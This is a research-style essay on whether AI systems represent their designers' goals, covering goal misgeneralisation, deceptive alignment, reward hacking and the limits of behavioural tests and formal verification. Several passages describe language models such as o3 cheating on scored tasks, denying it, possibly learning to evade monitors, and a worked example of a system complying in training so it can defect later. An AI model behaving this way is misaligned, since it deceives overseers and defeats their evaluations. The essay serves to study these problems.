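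Rajcic and Søgaard argue against internal methods on the grounds that different systems can pursue the same goal by quite different means, so there may be no common sign of it. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a probe given the raw weights could not identify which task a network had learned. This is weak evidence, because the probe failed to extract information that the weights contained. The weights determine everything such a network does, and running each network on a few examples from both tasks would probably have shown which one it had learned.

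Their better argument rests on a study of mice by Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues (2024), who found cells that track how far the animal has got through a task, whichever goal it is heading for. An animal guided in this way need not represent the goal itself. Something similar may be happening in GPT-OSS-20B, where probes estimated the number of steps remaining to the goal with an average error of about three steps.

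Rajcic and Søgaard deny that such measurements are objective, but they accept that the measures may be useful if researchers state their assumptions. Their objection seems fair for behavioural scores, because somebody has to choose the goal, the variables and the range of situations, even though everyone will calculate the same number once those are fixed. The objection has less force against interventions. The Sokoban agent took the long route when researchers altered certain activations, and it would have done so whether or not anybody called those activations a plan.

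### Changing the plan without changing the goal

When Bush and colleagues steered their agent onto the long route, it still solved the puzzle. They had changed its plan but not its goal, which shows that looking for a plan in a network is different from looking for a goal. The network also has some information about the world. Eight of the channels that Taufeeque and colleagues examined mainly show where the targets are, and the weights that extend paths encode how each push changes a box's position.

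Whether the network represents its *goal* depends on how we interpret those eight channels. They help to stop paths at the targets, and the same target leads to different pushes depending on where the boxes are. They may therefore pass Ward's test, which requires that a directive state be able to help bring about an outcome through different behaviours. On a stricter view, the channels only represent where the targets are, and the network pushes boxes towards the targets because its weights start paths there, much as a calculator adds correctly because of its wiring. An experimenter could test the channels directly by writing a false target into them and seeing whether the agent takes a box to it. If it did, this would show that the agent represents *where* to put boxes, but not that it has a separate state for wanting them there, one that could be replaced with the aim of keeping every target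 clear.

For GPT-OSS-20B, the evidence supports a weaker conclusion. The model reaches the goal square wherever the researchers put it, so information in the prompt about that square must affect which step it chooses. On a liberal view of representation, this is enough to say that the model represents the goal it has been given. The probes found a rough map, some information about the next step and slight traces of a longer plan, but nobody has shown that the model uses any of these to choose its steps. The theorems about world models don't show this either, because they don't identify which activations an agent uses.

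The useless key also raises the possibility that the model has goals besides the one in its prompt. It might collect keys as a goal in its own right, out of a habit from training, or because it misunderstood the instructions. Adams and Dickinson separated goals from habits in rats by making the food unpleasant. A comparable experiment would be to tell the model that picking up a key loses the game, and see whether it still goes out of its way to get one.

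## Does a system that represents its designers' intention act on it?

The corridor robots reached their dock without any information about their designers' wishes, and storing a sentence about those wishes would not by itself have made them move. Among real trained systems, some game-playing agents pursue something that merely accompanied the intended goal in training, and some language models cheat on a task even though they can say that the user would object.

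### Why training produces stand-ins

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a number, the *reward*, for the results. The training procedure then adjusts the system's weights to make the actions that earned more reward more likely. This adjustment doesn't depend on why the system chose those actions, so, as in the corridor, training can't distinguish between goals that lead to the same actions in every training run.

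Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the unintended goal a *proxy*. They say goal misgeneralisation requires training varied enough for the system to learn skills that work in new settings, and a proxy that is correlated with the intended goal in training but not afterwards. They expect systems to learn a proxy when it is easier to detect than the intended goal or comes up more often. For example, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but most people care more about food and love.

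Designers can also reward the wrong thing, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls *goal misspecification*. A system may then score highly while doing something nobody wanted. In goal misgeneralisation, the system scores badly once its circumstances change, even if the reward is right.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character runs from left to right, past monsters and other obstacles, to collect a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to test whether agents could cope with levels they had not seen before. The coin always lay at the far right.

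Langosco and colleagues used the game to demonstrate goal misgeneralisation experimentally for the first time. They trained an agent with the coin in its usual place, giving it 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

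An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

The coin had always been beside a wall, so the agent might have been heading for the wall. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right.

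The agent consisted of an *actor*, which chooses the moves, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward lies ahead and so guides the actor's training. The critic had learned something different from the actor. Its estimates were highest at the wall and about the same whether or not a coin was in view, so anyone who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would have expected it to stop at the wall.

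In another game, the agent earned points by opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. GPT-OSS-20B's tendency to fetch unnecessary keys looks similar, but nobody has shown that it has the same cause.

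### Preventing and predicting stand-ins

Varied training helps a good deal. Langosco and colleagues' agent did much better when they placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere.

But rare exceptions may not always be enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, consider a mouse in mazes where the cheese is usually in one corner. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the cheese is elsewhere in 1 per cent of the mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner then falls short of the best possible average score by at most 0.01. If training stops as soon as a policy comes that close to the best, it may stop with a mouse that always goes to the corner. The proof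 shows only that this can happen. In CoinRun, exceptions in 2 per cent of levels were enough to make a large difference.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training the mouse against an opponent that tries to pick the mazes with the most *regret*, the best possible score minus the mouse's own. A mouse that ignores the cheese has little regret when the cheese is in the corner, so the opponent keeps moving the cheese away. If training brings the worst regret to within 0.01 of the lowest achievable, the mouse will fall short by at most 0.01 on any mixture of those mazes. In experiments, existing methods of this kind were more robust than ordinary training but still sometimes produced the wrong goal. The guarantee also covers only the mazes the opponent can generate, and it assumes the reward is right in all of them. A designer who never thought of a charging dock without power might not have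 put one in the simulator.

Researchers may be able to predict which stand-in an agent will learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross in small mazes. Most learned to find one object and then a second. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, some of which it had never seen, and recorded which object it reached first.

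Training had not prepared the agents for this choice, but their preferences were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used some of the pairs to calculate a score for each object for each agent, and the scores correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73 per cent of the other pairs. Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second, even when the second stage no longer rewarded them.

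An object's shape usually influenced these agents' choices more than its colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite with an agent they trained to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. Designers therefore can't rely on a general rule about which features an agent will learn to pursue. Brown and Young built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history fairly accurately, but only for these small mazes.

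### Three routes to the training objective

With enough varied training, a system might have to learn the training objective itself. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, asked how this could happen. A *mesa-optimiser*, in their terms, is a trained system that searches among possible plans, comparing them by an objective that it represents internally. Hubinger and colleagues describe three routes by which such a system could come to match its training objective:

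- *Internalisation.* Training changes the system's own objective until it is the training objective. In CoinRun, the system would want coins.
- *Pointing.* The system learns what the training objective is, as a fact about the world, and its own objective becomes "whatever that is". Hubinger and colleagues call this *corrigible alignment*.
- *Deceptive alignment.* The system learns the same fact but wants something else. It complies because it expects training to change its objective if it doesn't.

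All three systems would collect the coin in training. If the designers later decided that they wanted diamonds, a system whose goal was to collect coins would keep collecting them, while one whose goal was to pursue the designers' current objective would switch to diamonds. The deceptive system would stop complying when it no longer expected anyone to modify it.

Hubinger and colleagues show why a system with a different goal could still do what its designers intend. Suppose a robot wants to reach corner B as often as possible, while its trainers reward it for reaching corner A. The robot will make five runs, and training can change it only after the first and second runs. If it goes to B on the first run, training will make it want A, and it will reach B only once. If it instead goes to A on the first two runs, it can go to B on the other three.

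For this strategy to make sense, the robot must care about later runs, know what training is selecting for, and expect the selection to end. Hubinger and colleagues think a system that meets these conditions is more likely to become deceptive than to start pointing to the training objective. Many wrong objectives fit the training runs, and a deceptive system's good behaviour removes the pressure to correct its objective. The argument is theoretical and applies only to systems that search with a definite objective. Langosco and colleagues stress that an agent can misgeneralise without being a mesa-optimiser, and they do not claim that their agents were mesa-optimisers.

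Pointing and deception both require the system to represent the training objective, so we could not tell which was happening just by finding that representation. Even a system that pointed faithfully to its training objective could disappoint its designers if they had rewarded the wrong thing.

### Whether reward becomes the aim

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner objects to the common assumption that a system trained with reward will come to want reward. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to do this, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot may later learn that the button controls its training, but that gives it no reason to press the button. Turner would say the robot was aiming at reward only if it reliably chose reward when it could have either the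 reward or the rubbish in the bin, but not both.

Turner argues that training need not eventually produce systems that seek reward, even though it keeps whatever earns reward, just as evolution selected animals for passing on their genes without making that their main aim. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that reliably accompanies it. If the target is always the only red object in the room, training favours reaching red objects just as strongly as reaching the target. Philosophers had the same difficulty deciding whether the frog's snap was for food or for small dark things.

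Turner's argument shows that reward need not become a system's aim, though it sometimes may. He limits the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly, and says he had not analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a language model. Such a model has already learned about reward from its training text, so reinforcement could strengthen a tendency to seek it. But his argument casts doubt on Hubinger and colleagues' expectation that a system will learn the training objective if it is trained enough, because it might instead learn a large collection of things that usually accompany reward.

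### Cheating while knowing the rules

The CoinRun agent could not know what its designers wanted, but language models often can. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that several models cheated in its tests of programming and AI research. The report concentrates on OpenAI's o3. Instead of doing the work, o3 sometimes interfered with the scoring or looked for the answers METR used to check its work. Researchers call this *reward hacking* or *specification gaming*.

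After o3 had produced one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that it had done what the user wanted. METR also tried adding instructions to the prompt of one task, running each version 20 times. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. When told that the work would help scientists, o3 still cheated in 14 of the 20 runs.

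These tasks were unusual. An earlier version of o3 cheated in only 0.7 per cent of runs on METR's larger set of tasks, although METR may have missed some cases. Cheating was over 43 times as common on a smaller set, where o3 could often see exactly how METR would score it. METR suggests that models may also treat some tasks as games in which finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge.

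The cheating does not contradict Turner, because o3 received no reward for its scores in METR's tests. METR thinks that o3 had learned to cheat in training and kept cheating in similar situations. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) supports this explanation. It compared four pairs of models in eight settings. The second model in each pair had received extra reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning, and it gamed its task more often than the first in every pair, by between 32 and 170 per cent. On average, the rate rose by 301 per cent in programming tasks and 43 per cent in the others, which included customer service and sales. Part of the increase may reflect greater skill, since the first models sometimes made too little progress to be able to cheat.

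Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found that models exploited a flaw much less when explicitly told not to, though some still did. This is better evidence about whether models use what they know of an intention than any answer they give afterwards, because if stating the user's wishes changes a model's behaviour, its information about those wishes must affect what it does. In METR's task, however, that information had almost no effect on o3.

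Newer models still cheat. METR (2026) detected cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up.

### Did the model know at the time?

METR asked o3 about a plan o3 had already written. The model might have judged the plan only when asked, much as a reader judges somebody else's work.

Denials are no more conclusive. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. They often said their actions were allowed, and the institute thinks some may have misunderstood the rules.

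The reasoning a model writes before it acts is better evidence. METR and OpenAI checked some of o3's private reasoning and found that it discussed the same strategies as the final answers. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), some models acknowledged the rules of a game, dismissed the legitimate options and then broke the rules. Models that had broken a rule once almost always did so again. That makes an accident unlikely, but a model that had misunderstood the rules would also repeat the same illegal move.

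*BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of machine-learning tasks with tempting shortcuts, gives some idea of how often models notice what they are doing. It used another model to classify what agents wrote in 681 cases of reward hacking. The agents identified the shortcut or questioned its validity in 59.3 per cent of the cases. In 42.7 per cent of all the cases, they identified it but presented it as a successful strategy. An agent that writes this way represents the shortcut, but may not represent it as something the user would object to.

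*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reports that signals of reward hacking often appear in a model's activations before its output. Such a signal can predict that the model will cheat even if it doesn't represent that cheating is forbidden.

In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) identified one such state more precisely. They used everyday stories, none about cheating, to find a pattern of activations that corresponds to a task going badly. On very difficult or impossible programming tasks, this pattern grew stronger over the steps before a model cheated. Subtracting a moderate amount of it made one model, Qwen3.6-27B, cheat less, but subtracting more made the model interpret failed tests as passed. In GPT-OSS-20B, the pattern was no stronger when the model cheated than when it failed without cheating. So the state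 was active at the time and affected what Qwen did, but it seems to represent that the task is going badly, not that the user would disapprove.

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a closer candidate. It examines *features* (patterns of activity that correspond to particular concepts) connected with forbidden actions. *White-Box Interpretability*, in its notes on the card, reports that at moderate strength these features made the model more likely to carry out the action, while at high strength they made it refuse. If that is right, the model had some representation of wrongdoing while it was acting, but whether this stopped the model depended on how strong the representation was.

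### Comparing the risks

A system that doesn't represent its designers' intention may fail wherever the goal it learned differs from what they intended. The failure can be serious because the system keeps its skills. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent competently pursuing the wrong goal can do more harm than one that stops working. But the CoinRun agent could not have behaved well just because somebody was testing it, so moving the coin was enough to expose its mistake.

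A system that represents its designers' intention has an advantage in cases that nobody listed. For example, it could work out that a dock without power is useless to them, even if every dock in training worked. It could also use the same information to work out what they would object to, and therefore what to hide. METR worries that penalising detected cheating will teach models to cheat in ways that monitors miss, and cites some experimental evidence of this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic found features related to concealment and strategic manipulation when it examined misconduct by earlier versions of Mythos.

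In much of the cheating METR saw in 2025, the models described their methods openly, and their programs usually failed in obvious ways. METR called the behaviour "relatively benign (if annoying)". In those cases, the models' knowledge of the user's intention apparently neither prevented the cheating nor helped to disguise it.

Neither kind of system is therefore preferable in every situation. For a fixed job in a small and well-understood range of conditions, a system that only tracks the goal may be safer, because it has no information it could use to deceive anyone. In an open-ended job, such a system is likely to meet a case where its stand-in fails. A system for that job needs to represent what its designers want, and the designers then have to make sure it uses the representation as they hope.

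### AI without a goal to pursue

Deceptive alignment requires a system with a goal of its own, so some researchers have asked whether capable systems need goals at all. Rohin Shah argues in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* that they don't. Some theorems imply that an agent with preferences should pursue them consistently if it doesn't want others to take advantage of it, but none implies that an intelligent system must have preferences. Shah suggests several alternatives. In one, people give a system orders in ordinary language, and it interprets them with common sense. When given a new order, it would not insist on finishing the old one, because it would understand that nobody wanted that. In another, many limited services each work on a short task. More recently, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposed Scientist AI, which would not be an agent, as a safer path.

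The researcher Wei Dai replied that he was about equally pessimistic about both approaches. He argued that goal-directed systems are efficient without further work and that a theory of how they behave already exists. Alternatives, he said, might have to become more goal-directed to compete, and would depend more on people, who can be corrupted or manipulated. Shah answered that a system with some chance of causing a catastrophe is not so efficient, and that goals have to come from people too. He agreed that the lack of a good theory was the biggest drawback of his approach. He also thought that economic pressure would probably make advanced systems goal-directed by default, and he claimed only that nobody had ruled out the alternatives.

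A system without a goal would still need to represent intentions. Shah's common-sense system would have to represent a great deal about what people mean, perhaps more than a system that followed its orders literally. It would use this information differently, since it would have no separate goal to protect.

Systems may also have goals to different degrees. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith contrasts *clean* with *messy* goal-directedness. In a clean system, the goal is separate from the general abilities for pursuing goals, so changing the goal redirects all the abilities. Machine B, with its stored number, is a tiny example. In a messy system, goals, beliefs and skills are mixed together in many habits and impulses that particular situations trigger. Carlsmith thinks people are somewhere in between. Someone can plan a complicated journey to a place she has never visited, and also take a biscuit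 from a jar without deciding to.

If o3 is messy in this way, its cheating is less puzzling. One part of what it learned may let it judge a plan correctly, while a habit from training produces the plan. It need not be protecting a secret goal.

Messiness may also make sustained deception harder. Carlsmith imagines two workers on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and takes the job to earn money for animal charities, while Fred enjoys the work. Bob will probably do the job less well, because his compassion will interfere. A system that only pretended to share its designers' aims might have the same problem, although Carlsmith notes that spies can do good work for governments they despise. He thinks such deception probably requires cleaner goal-directedness than many useful tasks do. But if a system is messy enough, nobody can predict what it will do in new situations by asking which goal it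 is pursuing.

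## What can behavioural tests and formal proofs certify?

When a system's goals are mixed up with its habits, as o3's may be, an inspector might do better to examine only its behaviour. She can test it on many cases, or try to prove that it behaves acceptably in every case of a certain kind. Neither method requires her to know whether anything in the system represents a goal.

### What a clean run of tests shows

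If a system passes 3,000 independent trials without a failure, an inspector can state with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. A system that failed 0.1 per cent of the time would have a chance of 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5 per cent, of passing them all. As a rule of thumb, *n* trials without a failure give an upper limit of 3/*n* on the failure rate at this confidence level, so it takes about three million such trials to show that a system fails less than once in a million cases. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16 per cent.

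The limit holds only if future cases come from the same source as the trials. A CoinRun agent could pass 3,000 levels with the coin at the far right, then run past the coin when somebody moved it. Random trials can also miss rare cases from the same source. If one case in 10,000 is of some unusual kind, 3,000 trials have a 74 per cent chance of including none of them, and the system might fail on every case of that kind. The trials must also be new to the system. Developers who keep retraining it until it passes a fixed set of 3,000 cases have shown only that it passes those cases.

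### Proving what a network will do

A proof can cover cases that nobody has tried, because a trained network calculates its output by fixed arithmetic, and an inspector can reason about that arithmetic for a range of inputs at once.

Take a tiny network with one input, *x*, which can be any number from 0 to 4. It has two neurons. The first outputs *x* − 1, or 0 if that is negative, and the second outputs 3 − *x*, or 0 if that is negative. The network adds the two together, and we want to prove that the total never exceeds 3. Each neuron can reach 3 by itself, so adding their separate limits shows only that the total can't exceed 6. Splitting the problem into cases works better:

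- If *x* is below 1, the first neuron outputs 0, so the total is 3 − *x*, which is at most 3.
- If *x* is between 1 and 3, the total is (*x* − 1) + (3 − *x*), which is always 2.
- If *x* is above 3, the second neuron outputs 0, so the total is *x* − 1, which is at most 3.

The cases cover infinitely many inputs, so no test could find a counterexample. Many verification programs work in much the same way. They calculate rough limits first, and where those limits are too loose, they split the problem into cases. But the number of cases can grow very quickly. A network with 300 such neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, on-off combinations, so a verifier has to settle nearly all of them without checking each one.

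The best-known example of this work uses networks from ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its designers calculated the best advice for a huge number of situations and stored it in a table. The table was too big for an aircraft's computer, so researchers trained 45 small networks, with 300 neurons each, to reproduce it. The networks receive the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft and output one of five commands: do nothing, or turn weakly or strongly to the left or right.

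In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a verifier for networks of this kind, and used it to check ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks. One was that the network commands a turn if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Such a proof depends only on the network's weights. It would still be valid if nothing in the network represented a collision, or if the weights had come from a random number generator. Likewise, showing that a thermostat has a regulating set, a group of acceptable states that it never leaves, guarantees what it will do without settling what it represents.

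### From the network to the aircraft

A network that always commands a turn might still turn the aircraft too late or in the wrong direction. Julian and Kochenderfer explained in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) that a proof of safety must also include how the aircraft move in response to the commands.

Bak and Tran (2022) attempted such a proof in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They simplified the task by assuming perfect sensors, a drone that follows every command instantly, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed. They also rounded the positions, headings and speeds before giving them to the networks, so that only finitely many inputs were possible. Then they worked backwards, second by second, from every possible near-collision, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart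 horizontally and have no vertical separation, to see whether an ordinary flight could lead to it.

Within a minute, Bak and Tran found flights in which the rounded version failed. When they replayed these flights without the rounding, the original networks failed too. In one case, the drone was already moving out of the path of a faster aircraft behind it, and the system turned it back into that path. When they limited the drone's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they were able to prove the rounded version safe, checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. That proof doesn't cover the original networks. They also proved the rounded version safe with the drone's speed fixed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185. But with the drone flying at 964 feet per second, they again found a failure in the original networks.

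Random testing would probably have missed that failure. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations of encounters in which the aircraft were also closing vertically, and found an average of 0.07 near-collisions per batch. That is about seven in 150 million, so more than 90 of the batches must have contained none. The drone never flew faster than 343 feet per second in any of those near-collisions, so they would not have pointed to the one at 964 feet per second. An inspector who had run one clean batch could correctly certify a failure rate below 1 in 500,000 for encounters generated this way, even though the drone would fail every time it met the encounter at 964 feet per second.

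### What a proof needs

Bak and Tran could attempt their proof because somebody had defined a near-collision in feet, the aircraft followed known equations, and the networks were small enough to check. Few systems meet all three conditions.

Size is still a serious obstacle. In their report on a 2026 contest between verification programs, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*) write that neural network verification "remains an open problem". With an image classifier, a typical task is to prove that small changes to one picture won't change its label, which is much weaker than proving that the classifier recognises pictures correctly. Verifiers can also make mistakes. The contest gives 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Computers round their calculations, so when an input lies very close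 to the boundary between safe and unsafe, the verdict can depend on which software runs the network.

One compromise is to calculate upper and lower bounds on the probability of an unsafe output. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) does this for ACAS Xu networks. As with a statistical test, the user must specify how likely different inputs are.

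Another approach treats the original table as the specification. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, tested it on two simplified collision-avoidance systems, one for turning and one for climbing or descending. They ran trained networks on every entry in the original tables and put the entries that a network got wrong into a smaller table, which the aircraft would consult first. The combined system therefore agrees with the original table on every entry, however inaccurate the network is. The networks were right about at least 97 per cent of the entries. The combined system for turning was almost 1,000 times smaller than its original table, and the one for climbing or descending was more than 10 times smaller.

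This useful guarantee covers only the points listed in the table, and real aircraft will mostly be between them. The full versions of ACAS X are also up to 10,000 times larger than these two systems. Even perfect agreement with the table would not show that its advice is good, because that advice was calculated using people's assumptions about how aircraft move and how to weigh a collision against an unnecessary alarm. If those assumptions were wrong, the combined system would reproduce the resulting errors exactly.

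### Two rewards for one behaviour

Even complete knowledge of what a system does in one environment may not reveal its goal. Two designers could train the robot in the five-cell corridor with different rewards:

- *R*₁ = 1 for each minute in cell 5, and 0 for each minute elsewhere.
- *R*₂ = 0 for each minute in cell 5, and −1 for each minute elsewhere.

A robot that drives straight from cell 3 to cell 5 spends one minute of a ten-minute run in cell 4 and the other nine in cell 5. It scores 9 under *R*₁ and −1 under *R*₂. Every course scores 10 points more under *R*₁ than under *R*₂, so both rewards rank the courses in the same order and produce the same best behaviour from every starting cell. Measures of goal-directedness, which are based on how well a goal predicts a system's choices, can't distinguish the two rewards here either.

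*R*₁ and *R*₂ lead to different behaviour if the robot has a switch that turns it off and ends the scoring. A robot that maximises *R*₁ ignores the switch, because being off scores 0 and driving to cell 5 scores 9. A robot that maximises *R*₂ turns itself off at once, because 0 is better than −1. The designers would never have discovered this difference by watching robots without switches.

### Predicting decisions in a new environment

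A system's behaviour in one environment gives some information about what it will do in others. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how much an observer can infer under the favourable assumptions that the observer knows what the system is trying to maximise and that the system correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where it was observed.

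One of their examples is a medical system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Forty per cent of patients have good blood pressure. B helps all of these patients, while A helps half of them. Each treatment helps a third of the other patients. The system must now treat people who also take a drug that gives everyone good blood pressure, and the observer wants to know which treatment it will choose.

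Among the 40 per cent, B helps more people than A, and the difference is 20 per cent of all patients. But nobody has seen how the remaining 60 per cent would respond to either treatment once the drug had changed their blood pressure. B's overall advantage could be as low as 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, if A would help all of them and B none, or as high as 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, if the reverse were true. The system could believe either extreme and still have made perfect predictions before, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

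If instead 90 per cent of patients already had good blood pressure, and B again helped all of them while A helped half, B's advantage would be between 0.35 and 0.55. The observer could then rule out A. Watching the system in several environments can also narrow the range. How much we can learn from behaviour therefore depends on how closely the new environment resembles the old ones.

Bellot and colleagues also prove that if the observer knows only that part of the environment will change, and not how, she can't rule out any decision. Uncertainty about the goal makes prediction harder still. If the system pursues a stand-in with no known relation to the intended goal, the observer again can't rule out anything from its past behaviour. If she has reason to think that the stand-in usually agrees with the intended goal, she may still be able to draw some weaker conclusions.

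### When a system can respond to signs of a test

A test can also change the behaviour it is supposed to measure. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) illustrates this with agents that have to cross a grid containing deadly lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, the bridge over the lava has guardrails, but in real use only half the bridges do. An agent that always avoids the lava passes every test, but so does one that stays safe when it sees plenty of guardrails and takes a risky shortcut when it doesn't.

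His theorem has three assumptions:

- The evaluator sees the system's behaviour only in a finite set of interactions.
- The systems under consideration include some whose behaviour can depend on signs of being tested.
- At least two of these systems behave identically in every interaction the evaluator can see, but differently in others.

If two systems are equally likely to take each action at every point in a test, they are equally likely to produce any given set of results. Any rule for judging the results will therefore pass both systems equally often. This means the evaluator can't tell the two systems apart from the results, and compliance identifies only the class of policies that would pass the test.

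The theorem depends mainly on the third assumption, which already supposes that two such systems exist. It would hold even without the second assumption. For example, the CoinRun agent behaved in the usual levels like one that pursued coins, although it did not detect that it was being tested. But the second assumption makes the third more plausible, and it explains why running more tests of the same kind may not help. Santos-Grueiro does not present the theorem as a universal impossibility result. He also trained a language model to behave differently depending on how clearly its prompt signalled a test, which shows that such systems can exist but not that they are common.

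He also derives a more encouraging result. Suppose that tests and real use are equally likely, and let *I* be the mutual information between what a system observes and whether it is being tested, measured with natural logarithms. Then the probability of any action can differ between tests and real use by at most √(2*I*). If *I* is 0.005, the difference is at most 0.1, and if *I* is zero, there is no difference.

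Evaluators can therefore make tests more trustworthy by making them look more like real use. This is hard to do fully, because everything the system observes counts. A test that gives the system no real chance to move money may look different from a job that does. Even a difference of 0.1 matters a lot if the action is disastrous.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some researchers have argued that a theorem published by the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice in 1953 poses a deeper obstacle to certification. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, rather than of its code. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

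*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies the theorem to alignment. Its 2024 preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, gives an informal version of the argument. Suppose somebody claims to have a perfect verifier. A programmer could write a program that contains a copy of the verifier and runs it on the program's own code. The program misbehaves if the verdict is "aligned" and behaves well if it is "misaligned", so the verifier is wrong either way.

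This rules out a universal verifier that is always right and always gives an answer. It doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is safe, or from using a verifier that sometimes answers "don't know". The ACAS Xu networks are unaffected, because each performs a fixed number of calculations and stops. The theorem also doesn't cover every property people might care about. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that the theorem can't in general settle whether a machine has a given trait, such as being moral or contained.

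Melo and colleagues therefore propose building systems from parts with proven properties, combined only in ways that preserve those properties. They also want every system to be guaranteed to stop. Rice's theorem permits this, but combining parts in ways that preserve their properties is hard. A rule that keeps a drone clear of an intruder flying straight might not keep two drones apart if both follow it, because each would turn, and the rule is only proven to work when the other aircraft flies straight.

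The preprint also describes a filter that checks every output and replaces any it rejects with one already known to be acceptable. The filtered system always satisfies the check, but Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main practical difficulty is writing a check that expresses what people want.

If a system is certain to stop, an inspector could in principle check it by trying every possible input. But a message of 100 typed characters takes up 800 bits, which allows more than 10²⁴⁰ different messages. For most systems, the number of possible inputs is a more serious obstacle than Rice's theorem.

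In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects that a proof about one version of a system won't carry over after the system modifies itself. He argues that no algorithm can decide in general whether a modification will preserve safety, and that lasting certification is possible only for systems that no longer change what they compute. The first claim is another application of Rice's theorem and has the same limits. Engineers could still reject any modification that lacks its own proof, although this might block many useful ones. His argument does show that a certificate should name the version it covers, and that a system that keeps learning will need new certificates.

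### The case for better behavioural tests

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, think the usual tests fail because they record only whether a system succeeded. In one of their examples, two programming agents get the same score for making a faulty program pass its tests, but one repairs the fault while the other writes in the right answers for the tested cases. They say a score doesn't *identify* a property if two systems can have the same score and differ in that property.

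In a similar case from robotics, cited by Cherep and colleagues, a controller that ran its motors only at full power or not at all scored as well as ordinary controllers in simulation, though it could damage a real machine. In another study, simple rhythmic controllers that used no sensor data performed competitively with trained ones. When the researchers made the sensors unreliable, the trained controllers performed much worse, but the simple ones were unaffected.

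Cherep and colleagues recommend examining the sequence of actions and changing the environment in controlled ways, as biologists and psychologists do. In their earlier experiments, they altered prices, ratings and other cues on shopping pages and found that AI agents reacted to all of them far more strongly than people did. Moving the coin in CoinRun and spoiling a rat's food are tests of this kind.

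They are right that behavioural properties need behavioural tests. Someone can find out whether a shopping agent is too easily swayed by ratings by changing the ratings and watching what it buys, without knowing its ultimate goal. Santos-Grueiro agrees that tests can find failures and measure compliance under stated conditions. A failure is also more conclusive than a success, because one collision refutes the claim that a system never collides. But a new test distinguishes only systems that behave differently in it, so others may still differ in ways that nobody has thought to test.

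### Three kinds of certificate

The collision-avoidance system shows how much certificates can differ in what they promise:

| Certificate | Possible claim | What could make the claim misleading or false |
|---|---|---|
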